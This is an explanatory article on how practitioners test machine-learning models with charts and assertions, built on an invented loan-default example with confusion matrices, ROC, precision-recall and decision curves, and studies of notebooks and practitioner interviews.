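# How practitioners use visualisations to test machine-learning models for performance, fairness and drift

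## What a visual check of a model is

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its own rule for making predictions from past examples, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Practitioners judge these models largely by looking at charts, including error curves, bar charts that compare groups of people, plots of what a model responds to, and dashboards of live data. A visual check is a judgement about a model or its data that a person makes by looking at a chart. A formal test instead applies a rule fixed in advance and returns a verdict without a person's judgement. Examples include statistical hypothesis tests and assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition and stop the program, or report, when the condition is false. Checking by eye is much more common than using assertions in public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. In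 *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) classified 816 checking statements from such notebooks and found that 85% displayed something for a person to read and 15% were assertions.

### Held-out data

During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the examples. A good fit doesn't show that the model will predict new cases well, since it may have learned quirks of the examples along with any patterns that will recur. Builders therefore keep some labelled cases (ones whose outcome they already know) out of training and measure the model on these held-out data. Google's *Datasets*, a chapter of its public course on machine learning, recommends two held-out sets: a validation set for trying out changes and a test set for a last check. Both "wear out" with repeated use, because each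 decision that a builder bases on them fits the model a little more closely to their quirks. This applies to visual checks too, so if someone studies an error curve on the test set and then changes the model, the test set becomes a less reliable check, even though no program ever trained on it.

Careless splitting can spoil held-out data. Google describes a spam filter that reaches 99% precision (a measure explained below) on both training and test emails because many of the test emails are copies of training emails. A chart of those results would be accurate and look excellent, but it would not show the duplication. An assertion that no email appears in both sets would catch at least the exact copies.

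### A loan-default model

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. A lender has a model that predicts which applicants will default, that is, fail to repay their loans. The lender tests it on 10,000 held-out applicants, of whom 1,000 defaulted. The counts are round so that readers can redo the arithmetic. Real data of this kind are easy to find. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses a public dataset of 32,581 loans that records each applicant's age. In that dataset, 21.8% defaulted, about twice the share in the example.

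For each applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability of default. To turn scores into decisions, the lender sets a decision threshold and flags applicants who score at or above it for refusal or a closer look. In the example, the threshold is 0.2.

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against a threshold of 0.5 where one kind of error is more serious than the other or one outcome is much rarer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat the threshold as a choice about how many false positives to accept for each true positive. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery at a risk of 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary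 one. By the same reasoning, a lender who sets a threshold of 0.2, which is odds of one to four, accepts flagging up to four applicants who would have repaid for each one who would not. This interpretation depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about a fifth of applicants who score 0.2 should default.

Once the threshold is set, each applicant falls into one of four cells. The confusion matrix is the table that counts the applicants in each cell. "Positive" means the outcome the model is built to detect, here a default.

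| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.2 or above) | 600 true positives | 900 false positives | 1,500 |
| Not flagged (score below 0.2) | 400 false negatives | 8,100 true negatives | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from it by division:

- Recall is the share of actual positives that the model flags: 600 / (600 + 400) = 0.60. Other names for it are the true positive rate and sensitivity.
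- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual positives: 600 / (600 + 900) = 0.40.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model flags: 900 / (900 + 8,100) = 0.10.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model puts on the right side of the threshold: (600 + 8,100) / 10,000 = 0.87.

Recall and precision have the same numerator, and newcomers often confuse them. Van Calster and colleagues separate them by what a person knows at the time. Recall is calculated among people who turned out to have the condition, whereas precision is calculated among those flagged, and the flag is all that a doctor or loan officer has on the day. The two can differ widely. At the 10% threshold, the tumour model flagged 578 of 894 women. Of those flagged, 414 had a malignant tumour, and the model missed another 20 malignant cases, which gives a recall of 0.95 and a precision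 of 0.72. In the loan example, even a false positive rate of 0.10 means that the lender flags 900 of the 9,000 applicants who would have repaid, and they make up most of those flagged.

All four numbers are calculated at a threshold of 0.2 and change if the threshold does. If the lender raises the threshold, it flags fewer people, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Recall falls or stays level, while precision usually improves.

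Accuracy needs particular care when one outcome is rare. A rule that flags nobody is right about all 9,000 people who repaid and wrong about the 1,000 who did not, so its accuracy is 0.90, which is higher than the model's. The effect grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Google gives the example of a model that never predicts a positive when 1% of cases are positive. That model is 99% accurate but useless. If a missed default costs four times as much as a needless flag, as the lender's threshold implies, flagging nobody costs 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 units, while the model costs 4 × 400 + 900 = 2,500 and flagging everybody costs 9,000. A bar chart of the two accuracies would therefore be correct but still point the lender to the worse choice. A formal test requiring accuracy of at least 0.85 would do no better, since the model and the rule that flags nobody would both pass.

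### A histogram and an assertion

Suppose an analyst wants to check, before training a model, whether the data on applicants' ages is sound. Plotting software makes a histogram by dividing the range of ages into intervals, called bins, counting the applicants in each and drawing a bar for each count. The analyst judges the shape without a written rule, relying largely on what they already know about ages. Many applicants in their twenties and thirties, with a tail that thins out towards old age, would be unremarkable, but a second hump at 90 would be a reason to question the data.

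The assertion takes one line of Python:

`assert ages.between(18, 100).all()`

The program continues if every age is between 18 and 100 and stops if any age is not. It stops because the line begins with `assert`. Shome and colleagues point out that, without that word, the notebook displays "False" when a condition of this sort fails, and the next steps run anyway on data that break the assumption.

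The assertion works best for rare, definite errors. One applicant aged 17 among 10,000, or among ten million, is enough to trigger it, and nobody has to look at the data. In a histogram, the same applicant would probably share a bin with the 18- and 19-year-olds. Even in a separate bin, the applicant's bar would be only a fifth of a pixel high if the tallest bar stood for 1,500 people and measured 300 pixels. A histogram does reveal some gross errors, such as an age of 999, which usually makes the software stretch the axis and squeeze everyone else into one or two bars at the left edge.

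The assertion cannot catch errors that stay inside the permitted range. Maurino deliberately corrupted loan data to see how models would cope, and one of the corruptions, called noise, replaces values with others drawn evenly from the feature's original range. If this were done to 30% of the ages in the invented example, and the ages ran from 18 to 100, the 3,000 false ages would spread over 83 possible values, about 36 to each. About 720 of them would fall between 81 and 100. The assertion would still pass, but anyone who glanced at the histogram would see a long flat shelf where the tail should have thinned out.

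A quick look at a chart often misses flaws in the data. In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) showed people grids of twenty small charts, nineteen of clean random data and one with a planted flaw, and asked them to find the flawed one. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Across histograms, density plots (smoothed curves) and dot plots, participants found a spike of identical values in 59% of trials, a clump of outliers in 49% and a gap in 39%. Their success with histograms depended heavily on the number of bins. They found gaps only 7% of the time with seven bins, the number a common default rule gives for data of that size, but 36% of the time with fourteen.

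These rates do not apply directly to a working analyst, because the study used 30 crowd workers and charts of only 50 points each. Participants knew which kind of flaw to look for, which made the task easier than real inspection, but they had no subject knowledge, which made it harder. The finding about bins is more reliable, because it follows from how a histogram works. If an application form fills in the same birth year for everyone who skips the question, several hundred people appear at one age, and the assertion still passes. Ten-year bins put them in a bar that is only somewhat tall, while one-year bins show a spike.

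Some faults escape both checks. If a faulty merge shuffles ages among applicants, every value is still in range and the histogram is identical to the correct one. A scatterplot of age against length of credit history could reveal the fault, because the two are correlated in the data that Maurino used and the plot would lose its slope after a shuffle. But the analyst would have to think of drawing it, just as somebody would have to think of writing an assertion about the correlation.

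A formal test also requires judgement, because someone must decide beforehand what limits to set and how much error to tolerate. With limits of 18 and 100, a genuine applicant aged 101 will stop the program although nothing is wrong. Some ready-made tests can allow for such cases. The documentation for *expect_column_values_to_be_between*, a range check in the open-source data-testing library Great Expectations, describes a setting called "mostly", the share of values that must comply. At 0.99, the check would accept up to 100 out-of-range ages among the 10,000. Other tools check data against a whole list of expectations. For example, the data-validation component of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, compares statistics of the data with a written schema.

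The other large difference is that a person has to repeat a visual check whenever the data changes, while an assertion can be rerun without anyone's attention. A histogram that looked fine in March is no evidence about April's applicants. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) make this point about retraining in *Towards Automatic Translation of Machine Learning Visual Insights to Analytical Assertions*, since a team that updates a model on newer data has to reread the charts behind its earlier decisions. An assertion also records what someone once saw in a chart, though often only part of it.

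### What the charts are for

The same few chart types serve many purposes. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) covers 542 visualisation techniques for machine learning published up to September 2023. About 54% use scatterplots, 45% use bar charts and 32% use histograms. The techniques come from research articles, so these shares are a guide to what researchers design, and only an indirect one to what a lender's analysts usually draw.

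A chart's purpose depends largely on the stage the model has reached. *Towards Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2023) follows charts from the first exploration of the data, where the histogram of ages belongs, to the monitoring of a model in use. After that first exploration, charts have four main uses. Three begin before deployment, which is when the model starts to score new applicants whose outcomes are not yet known.

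Some charts compare the performance of several models. A lender with several candidate models might plot each one's recall against its false positive rate at many thresholds. Other charts compare groups. The lender splits the held-out applicants into slices, which are subsets defined by one or more attributes, such as applicants under 25, and compares their error rates. A model with a recall of 0.60 overall may have a much lower recall in one slice. A third kind of chart shows what the model responds to, for example by tracing how the score changes as an applicant's income rises.

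Analysts check for drift after deployment. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, such as a run of younger applicants after an advertising campaign. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, as when a recession makes people default at incomes that used to be safe. To look for data drift, an analyst plots live data against a reference window, the period or dataset used for comparison. The analyst also repeats the comparisons of performance and of groups as outcomes come in. But a loan may take months or years to default, and until then the lender can plot only the inputs and scores.

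## How often practitioners look and how often they test

Much of the evidence on how people check their models comes from public notebooks. Shome and colleagues proposed studying these notebooks in *Towards Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice* (2023). They argued that testing a model consists mostly of drawing charts and interpreting them with knowledge of the subject, and that researchers had made little use of those charts. The paper presented a research plan without results.

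Notebooks suit the purpose because they store a program's code, its output and any written notes in one file. An analyst writes the program in short blocks, called cells, and runs them one at a time, and each cell's output appears beneath it. If the lender's analyst draws a histogram of ages, the file holds the plotting command, the image and perhaps a comment that the ages look fine. A plain program file would hold only the command and the comment. But readers of the notebook can't tell whether the analyst studied the image, or what they concluded from it, unless the analyst wrote that down. And if the analyst edits a cell without rerunning it, the old output stays under the new code.

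The proposal was to mine the text, code and images. The two larger studies that followed mainly count lines of code, so they measure how often people display something but provide much less evidence of how people interpret it.

### Two studies of one collection

In *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024), Shome, Cruz and colleagues searched 297,800 notebooks from GitHub and Kaggle for assertions, print statements and last-line displays, where a notebook automatically shows the value of a cell's last line. About 25,000 notebooks (8.5%) contained at least one assertion, while 60% contained print statements and 40% contained last-line displays.

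These percentages are probably too low for machine-learning work, because the researchers took statements only from notebooks that import a machine-learning library but divided by every notebook they had collected. In their 2026 paper on the same collection, Shome and colleagues report that 195,575 notebooks passed this filter. If the filter was the same in both papers, about 13% of those notebooks contained an assertion and about 92% contained a print statement.

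People used assertions and displays for different things. Print statements most often showed performance metrics. Among last-line displays that called a plotting library, charts of categories, such as bar charts of counts, were the most common. The team also examined 82 assertions and 71 displays by hand, reading the surrounding code to work out what each was for:

| Purpose | Assertions (of 82) | Displays (of 71) |
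|---|---|---|
| Model performance | 11 | 33 |
| Shape of the data (numbers of rows, columns and so on) | 26 | 3 |

One likely reason for the difference is that analysts know in advance how many columns a table should have, but seldom know what recall a new model should reach. Some did set a figure, and one of the 11 performance assertions required an accuracy very close to 0.967. Only one of the 82 assertions checked for cases that appeared in both the training and validation data, the fault that spoiled Google's spam filter. These counts are better treated as illustrations than as rates, because the team selected statements for varied wording and stopped after 200 hours.

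The 2026 study classified statements more systematically. Shome and colleagues left out print statements, except any that came last in a cell, and extracted 1,092,780 assertions and last-line displays. Of the 816 they coded by hand, 85% were displays, which the paper calls "exploratory" statements, and 15% were assertions. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the team collected the GitHub notebooks on one day in June 2023, and the Kaggle notebooks date from late 2021. Both studies use the same notebooks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

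The 15% also depends heavily on how the researchers drew their sample. Kaggle supplied about 80% of all the statements but only 53% of those coded by hand, and the two sites differ enormously:

| | All statements | Assertions among them | Coded by hand | Assertions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 220,095 | 80,034 (36%) | 383 | 119 (31%) |
| Kaggle | 872,685 | 9,572 (1%) | 433 | 4 (1%) |
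| Both | 1,092,780 | 89,606 (8%) | 816 | 123 (15%) |

Assertions make up about 8% of statements in the full collection and, by the 2024 paper's counts, about 7% once exact duplicates are removed. Their share of the sample is higher mainly because GitHub has more weight in it, not because the team removed duplicates before sampling. Adding the 1.4 million print statements from the 2024 study would lower the share of assertions to roughly 4%, provided few of those statements were also last lines.

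None of these is the single correct rate. The separate figures for each site are more informative than an average, because about a third of the checking statements on GitHub are assertions and almost none on Kaggle are. A Kaggle competitor is usually preparing data for a contest, and the site itself scores the finished model on a public leaderboard, whereas GitHub projects more often contain code that people intend to reuse. A lender's internal notebooks might resemble either or neither, and companies may also require code reviews and tests that public notebooks don't show.

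### What the counts leave out

The "exploratory" category covers much more than visual checks. Suppose the lender's analyst ends one cell by displaying the first five rows of the loan table, another by displaying the recall of 0.60, and a third by drawing a histogram of scores. All three statements are exploratory, but only the third produces a chart. In the 2026 sample, 44% of exploratory statements displayed an existing object, which could be a plot, a table or a single value. Another 27% displayed the result of a new calculation, 18% displayed the size or structure of the data, and 11% displayed a statistical summary, a group that includes some plots of distributions. Charts have no category of their own, so the 85% is an upper limit on their share, which could be far lower.

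Some of the displays work as tests without using `assert`. One compares the number of rows before and after a change to the data, but Shome and colleagues count it as exploratory.

The study is more informative about when people check. Data preparation accounted for 40% of the statements and model evaluation for 21%. The rest fell in data collection, building input features, model building and training. On GitHub, assertions were the majority (60%) only in model building, where programmers confirm, for example, that each layer of a neural network produces output of the size the next layer requires. Assertions made up 34% of the statements in training and a smaller share in evaluation. So people mostly read results off the screen when deciding whether a model is good enough.

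Neither study counts fairness plots or drift plots, so their results are not evidence that practitioners neglect fairness or drift. A bar chart of recall by age group would be counted under the general category of displays made during evaluation. Charts of live data would mostly fall outside the collection, because people use notebooks mainly to develop a model before it goes into service. The 2023 proposal suggested gathering notebooks from competitions about fairness to see how people test for it, but neither of the later studies did so.

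### What practitioners describe

Interviews can reveal work that never appears in a public notebook. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build or manage machine-learning systems, from data scientists to the heads of small companies. All 18 worked to improve overall measures such as accuracy. Eleven also made up inputs to see where a model would fail. One of them recorded speech and compared the results from several transcription services. Ten built test sets for particular behaviours. One team kept sentences with common typing errors, paired with acceptable answers, and ran them before each release.

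That last habit comes close to a formal test, but the notebook studies would probably miss it because these teams often kept such checks in scripts or on internal websites. The assertion counts may therefore understate how much testing goes on in companies. The other eight interviewees did no such analysis, though all of them wanted to test in more detail, and one blamed the lack of a system that was easy to set up. None of those who did test specific behaviours used a standard framework, mainly because the existing ones didn't fit their data or models. Testing could also slow development, as in one team whose test set had grown so large that allowing fewer than five failures made progress very difficult.

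Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described difficulty communicating a model's performance to managers and others. In one company, managers often based decisions on a high F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall, although clients needed different balances between the two. The loan model, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.60, has an F1 score of 0.48. A model with those two values swapped would have the same score, but it would miss 600 of the 1,000 defaulters instead of 400, and would wrongly flag about 267 applicants instead of 900.

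Cabrera and colleagues then built a tool, also called Zeno, that draws histograms of a dataset's attributes and recalculates a model's performance for whatever part of the data the user selects. They tried it with four practitioners. One, a researcher auditing a model that detects breast cancer in X-ray images, had until then relied entirely on overall metrics calculated by scripts. The model was 80% accurate overall, but by selecting parts of the histograms, the researcher found that it did markedly worse on images of denser tissue. The images had come with almost no descriptive data, so the researcher first had to write code to measure properties, such as grey levels, that the histograms could show.

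Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked each of 18 practitioners to decide whether a flawed image classifier was ready for use. In the scenario, an intern had built it to tell blind people what kind of room they were in. Participants received the model's accuracy on test data, its confusion matrix and some sample images. The researchers had planted several faults. The images were polished photographs from the web, whereas users would take everyday pictures with simple cameras. Every living room in the training data contained a television, and no other type of room did.

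Participants typically started with the confusion matrix and looked for the rooms that the model mixed up most often. This is a sensible first step, and interviewees in *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on another visual tool, treated measures from the confusion matrix as standard procedure. But the matrix could not show the difference between web photographs and everyday ones, because the test images also came from the web. Only two of the 18 participants suggested that the model might perform poorly with changes such as darker pictures. Three quarters of the participants with more computer vision experience discussed searching for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them.

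Most participants who formed a theory about a fault made a correction, such as adding training images, and checked whether the results improved, rather than testing the theory separately. Only three described a direct test. One, having noticed that the kitchen pictures all contained white objects, would mask everything else in a picture and see whether the model's score for "kitchen" went up. To understand why the model made a prediction, participants relied almost entirely on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. None used the debugging tools that researchers had published.

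The participants also had no shared standard for when to stop. One wanted an accuracy above 95% because the users' safety was at stake, some would leave the choice to the client, and others would compare the model with earlier ones. Another no longer looked at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9%. These findings come from hour-long conversations about an imaginary case, and people may take more or less care with a model of their own. The pattern is still worth taking seriously, because the scenario contained strong hints about the photographs and few participants followed them up.

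More recent evidence on training is limited. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a survey from August and September 2025 that received 22 responses from a few organisations. It asked about quality attributes, the named properties that a team can test a component for. About 12 respondents (54.4%) were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them.

### Published tools as evidence of practice

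Researchers have published hundreds of visual tools for examining models, but Subramonyam and Hullman, in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, give good reasons not to treat that literature as a description of how people work. They analysed 52 papers from 2010 to 2022 that presented interactive visualisations meant to help people understand or improve models, and recorded how each paper evaluated its tool.

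All 52 papers used a case study, in which an expert or an imagined user works through an example to reach an insight. Thirty-four collected users' opinions of the tool, but only eight measured how well people performed with it. Nineteen described or measured an effect on the model or the process of building it, such as a change in accuracy. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence that using the tool improved anything.

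A successful case study shows that a tool can help at least once, but it would take more cases and a comparison to show that people who use the tool do better on average than people with their usual charts. The testers were often few, and Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), a news article on the review, notes that many of them had helped design the tools they were assessing. Many papers also used familiar public datasets, on which a new tool can appear to succeed by rediscovering patterns that experts already know.

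The review may even make the field look better than it is, because Subramonyam and Hullman left out papers that had no evaluation. They also excluded work focused on trust and fairness, so their figures don't apply to tools for comparing groups of people. They studied how researchers evaluate tools, not how many practitioners adopt them. The two sets of interviews are better evidence on adoption, and the practitioners in them used neither standard testing frameworks nor researchers' debugging tools.

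### Checking work done by AI

The notebooks in these counts are too old to show the effect of AI systems that write analysis code. A survey from July and August 2025 gives some idea of it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each described one occasion on which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The commonest answers, along with two rare ones, were:

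| How they checked | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected output other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used a suite of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Looking at a plot was nearly six times as common as using a test suite. Both shares are probably underestimates, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only the steps that people mentioned and treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly described a test suite. Even so, the use of test suites in these accounts contrasts sharply with the same people's general habits, since 28.7% reported using unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) about half the time or more. In about a fifth of the accounts the task was to make or change a chart, so some people who looked at a plot were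 only inspecting what they had asked for.

People's confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported using. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. So when an analyst vouches for AI-written code, a team can't assume the analyst tested it.

Most of these respondents used chat assistants, chiefly ChatGPT. People who copy code from a chat window and run it themselves normally see the output, whereas an agent runs the code and selects which output to show. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten scientists use an agent, Anthropic's Claude Science, to analyse their own tissue images. The agent produced 75 visualisations, none of them interactive. All ten scientists inspected images to judge its work, and four opened the data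 in napari, a separate image viewer where they could zoom in and switch between markers. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing as it worked.

In one session a scientist wanted to check a segmentation, the step in which software marks out individual cells. The scientists have no correct answers to compare a segmentation with, so they check it by laying the boundaries over the tissue and looking. The agent returned static plots and counts of the cells it had flagged, but the scientist found these unhelpful ("it just made plots") and wanted to see the actual cells. Getting a working view in napari took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt.

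Claude Science also includes a second AI system that reviews the analysis and reports possible errors as text. Its reviews are hard to classify as visual inspection or testing, because no person looks at a chart and the reviewer doesn't apply a rule fixed in advance. Its verdicts are therefore less predictable than an assertion's.

These sessions are only indirect evidence about model testing. The participants were biologists analysing tissue, and they may have looked more carefully than usual because they were thinking aloud while two researchers watched. An unobserved analyst who asks an agent to build a loan model and summarise the results might read the summary without opening any plots.

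## Comparing the predictive performance of models

A lender can compare candidate models at one threshold with confusion matrices, or across all thresholds with curves. Each chart leaves out something that another shows.

### Confusion-matrix heat maps

A heat map colours each cell of the confusion matrix by its count, usually with darker shades for larger values. When a model chooses among many categories, dark cells off the diagonal show which ones it confuses. With two outcomes and raw counts, the colours mostly show how common each outcome is. In the loan example, the 8,100 true negatives get the darkest shade. The other three cells, which include all the model's errors, hold between 400 and 900 people each and look almost equally pale.

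Plotting software can divide the counts by row or column totals before colouring them, which is called normalising. The loan matrix has the model's decisions in its rows and the outcomes in its columns, so the two versions are:

| Cell | Count | Divided by row total (decision) | Divided by column total (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 600 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Flagged, repaid | 900 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
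| Not flagged, defaulted | 400 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 8,100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Dividing the counts by outcome totals puts recall and the false positive rate in the top row, while dividing them by decision totals puts precision in the top left cell. The cell for the 900 applicants whom the model wrongly flags is the palest on the outcome-normalised map but darker than the true positives on the decision-normalised one. The usual mistake is to read 0.60 in the top left corner of the outcome-normalised map as meaning that 60% of flagged applicants default, when only 40% do.

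The label "normalised by row" is ambiguous because some confusion matrices put the true outcomes in the rows and others put them in the columns. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) defines the matrix with the true outcomes in the rows "or vice versa". A caption such as "share of each outcome" is safer.

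### Score distributions

The confusion matrix reduces every score to a yes or no. To see the scores themselves, an analyst can draw one histogram for the applicants who defaulted and another for those who repaid. A violin plot shows the same distributions as smoothed shapes, each mirrored about its own axis. Van Calster and colleagues drew one for their ovarian tumour model, ADNEX. Women with benign tumours mostly had very low estimated probabilities of cancer, while the probabilities for women with malignant tumours were commonly moderate to high and more spread out.

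A line across the loan plot at 0.2 would have 60% of the defaulters' shape and 10% of the non-defaulters' shape above it. These percentages are the recall and the false positive rate, and moving the line shows how both change with the threshold.

Software often gives the two shapes equal areas, which misleads readers. Nine applicants repaid for every one who defaulted, so at a score where the shapes are equally wide, only about 10% of applicants default, even though the plot makes default look as likely as repayment. Plotting raw counts would show the true mix but would make the defaulters' shape very small.

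### ROC curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. The software ranks the applicants by score and starts with a threshold so high that the model flags nobody, which gives the point (0, 0). It then lowers the threshold past one applicant at a time. Each defaulter moves the curve up by 1/1,000 and each applicant who repaid moves it right by 1/9,000, until the model flags everyone at (1, 1). At a threshold of 0.2, the loan model is at (0.10, 0.60). Random scores would give a curve close to the diagonal, and better models have curves that bend further towards the top left corner.

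The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid, with ties counted as half. In the loan data, the AUROC is an average over 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

If an analyst mistakenly gives the software the yes-or-no flags instead of the scores, the error is easy to spot on the plot because the ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at (0.10, 0.60). The area under them is 0.75, regardless of the area under the curve that the scores would produce.

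The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a high curve is not evidence that the model is ready to make decisions. Reading it that way is a more common mistake. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for extensive surgery. Thresholds are also hard to find on the curve. A classification plot instead puts the threshold on the horizontal axis and measures such as recall on the vertical axis.

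Two curves can also cross. Richardson and colleagues simulated two models with indistinguishable full AUROCs, although one was much better among the highest scores and the other was better among lower scores. A lender with time to investigate only a few applicants would want the first model. To compare such models, they suggest calculating the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.1. Van Calster and colleagues reject these partial areas because the cut-off is not based on the costs of the decision. If the lender knows those costs, it can use them directly in a decision curve, described below.

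### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. The loan model is at a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.40. Better models come closer to the top right corner. True negatives affect neither precision nor recall.

On a precision-recall chart, random scores give a roughly horizontal line at the share of positives in the data, which is 0.10 for the loans. A precision of 0.40 is therefore four times the random baseline. In a dataset where half the applicants defaulted, the same precision would be worse than random. People who compare curves from two datasets without checking this baseline can easily rank the models wrongly.

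Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn against joining distant precision-recall points with straight lines, which is correct on a ROC plot but overstates precision here. For example, a straight line from the loan model's point at a threshold of 0.2 to the point where it flags everyone, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, passes through a precision of 0.25 at a recall of 0.80. To reach that recall, the lender must flag half of the remaining 400 defaulters and, if the two kinds of applicant are evenly mixed, half of the remaining 8,100 who repaid. That makes 800 true positives and 4,950 false positives, a precision of only 0.14.

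### The dispute over rare outcomes

Suppose that defaults fall from 10% to 1% of applicants and the model's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Among 10,000 applicants there are now 100 defaulters, of whom the model flags 60, and 9,900 others, of whom it flags 990. The ROC point is still (0.10, 0.60), but precision has dropped from 0.40 to 60 / 1,050 = 0.057. In general, where π is the share of positives,

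precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Many practitioners conclude from examples like this that ROC curves make a model look better than it is when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread the curves because a false positive rate of 0.10 looks small, and they forget that it applies to a very large group. Precision measures what matters in use, which is how many of the flagged cases are real. Recent guides still recommend precision-based measures. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says the precision-recall curve is often more informative for skewed data, because many false positives can still amount to a low false positive rate.

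Richardson and colleagues defend the ROC curve against this criticism. They simulated three models of different quality on datasets of 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUROC was the same at every share of positives, while the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC) changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove this dependence on the share of positives. AUPRC would therefore mislead an analyst who tests a model on datasets with different default rates to see whether it has improved. The ROC curve also loses no information, since anyone who knows the share of positives can calculate precision from it with the formula above.

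But the AUROC is stable only if the new negatives resemble the old ones. Suppose the lender keeps its original 10,000 applicants and adds 90,000 very safe ones, none of whom the model flags. Defaults again make up 1% of the total, but this time precision stays at 0.40 and the false positive rate falls to 900 / 99,000 = 0.009. The ROC curve looks much better only because the added cases are easy. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added low-scoring negatives to real data on antibodies. An analyst should therefore find out why the positives are rare before concluding that either curve is misleading.

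The argument about areas is separate from the one about curves. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed exactly how the two areas differ:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of cases flagged at t]

FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and both averages are over the scores of the actual positives. At the loan model's threshold, the second expression gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.40, which is the precision. AUPRC is thus an average of precision, and dividing by the share flagged gives far more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

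In the loan data, correcting an error at the top of the ranking raises average precision far more than correcting one lower down. Suppose the top-ranked applicant repaid and the second defaulted, and an improved model swaps them. Precision at that defaulter rises from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.0005 to the average over 1,000 defaulters. If the model instead moves the 600th defaulter from rank 1,500 to rank 1,499, above an applicant who repaid, the gain in average precision is nearly 1,900 times smaller. AUROC rises by one nine-millionth in both cases.

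McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing between AUPRC and AUROC based on how the model will be used, not how rare the outcome is. AUPRC suits tasks where false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests. AUROC suits comparisons with no specific use in mind and tasks where missing a case is the more serious error. AUPRC can also favour improvements for groups with more positives, which makes it risky where fairness between groups matters. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim. The most frequently cited source compared the precision-recall and ROC curves but did not claim that the area under either was a better metric.

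Practitioners have not settled on either AUPRC or AUROC. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition with about 471 negatives for each positive, chooses models by average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, and also reports AUROC. At that ratio, the loan model's rates would give a precision of about 0.013. One of the study's reasons is that a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list, which is a sound reason if clinics can follow up only a few patients. If they can follow up many and the main danger is a missed case, McDermott and colleagues' argument supports using AUROC, even though the condition is rare.

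### Decision curves

Neither area includes the costs of the two errors. A decision curve does, by plotting a quantity called net benefit against the threshold. For threshold t and n cases,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. At 0.2 it is 0.25, in line with the lender's willingness to accept four needless flags for each default it catches. The loan model's net benefit is 0.06 − 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0375. This is equivalent to catching 375 defaulters among the 10,000 applicants with no false positives.

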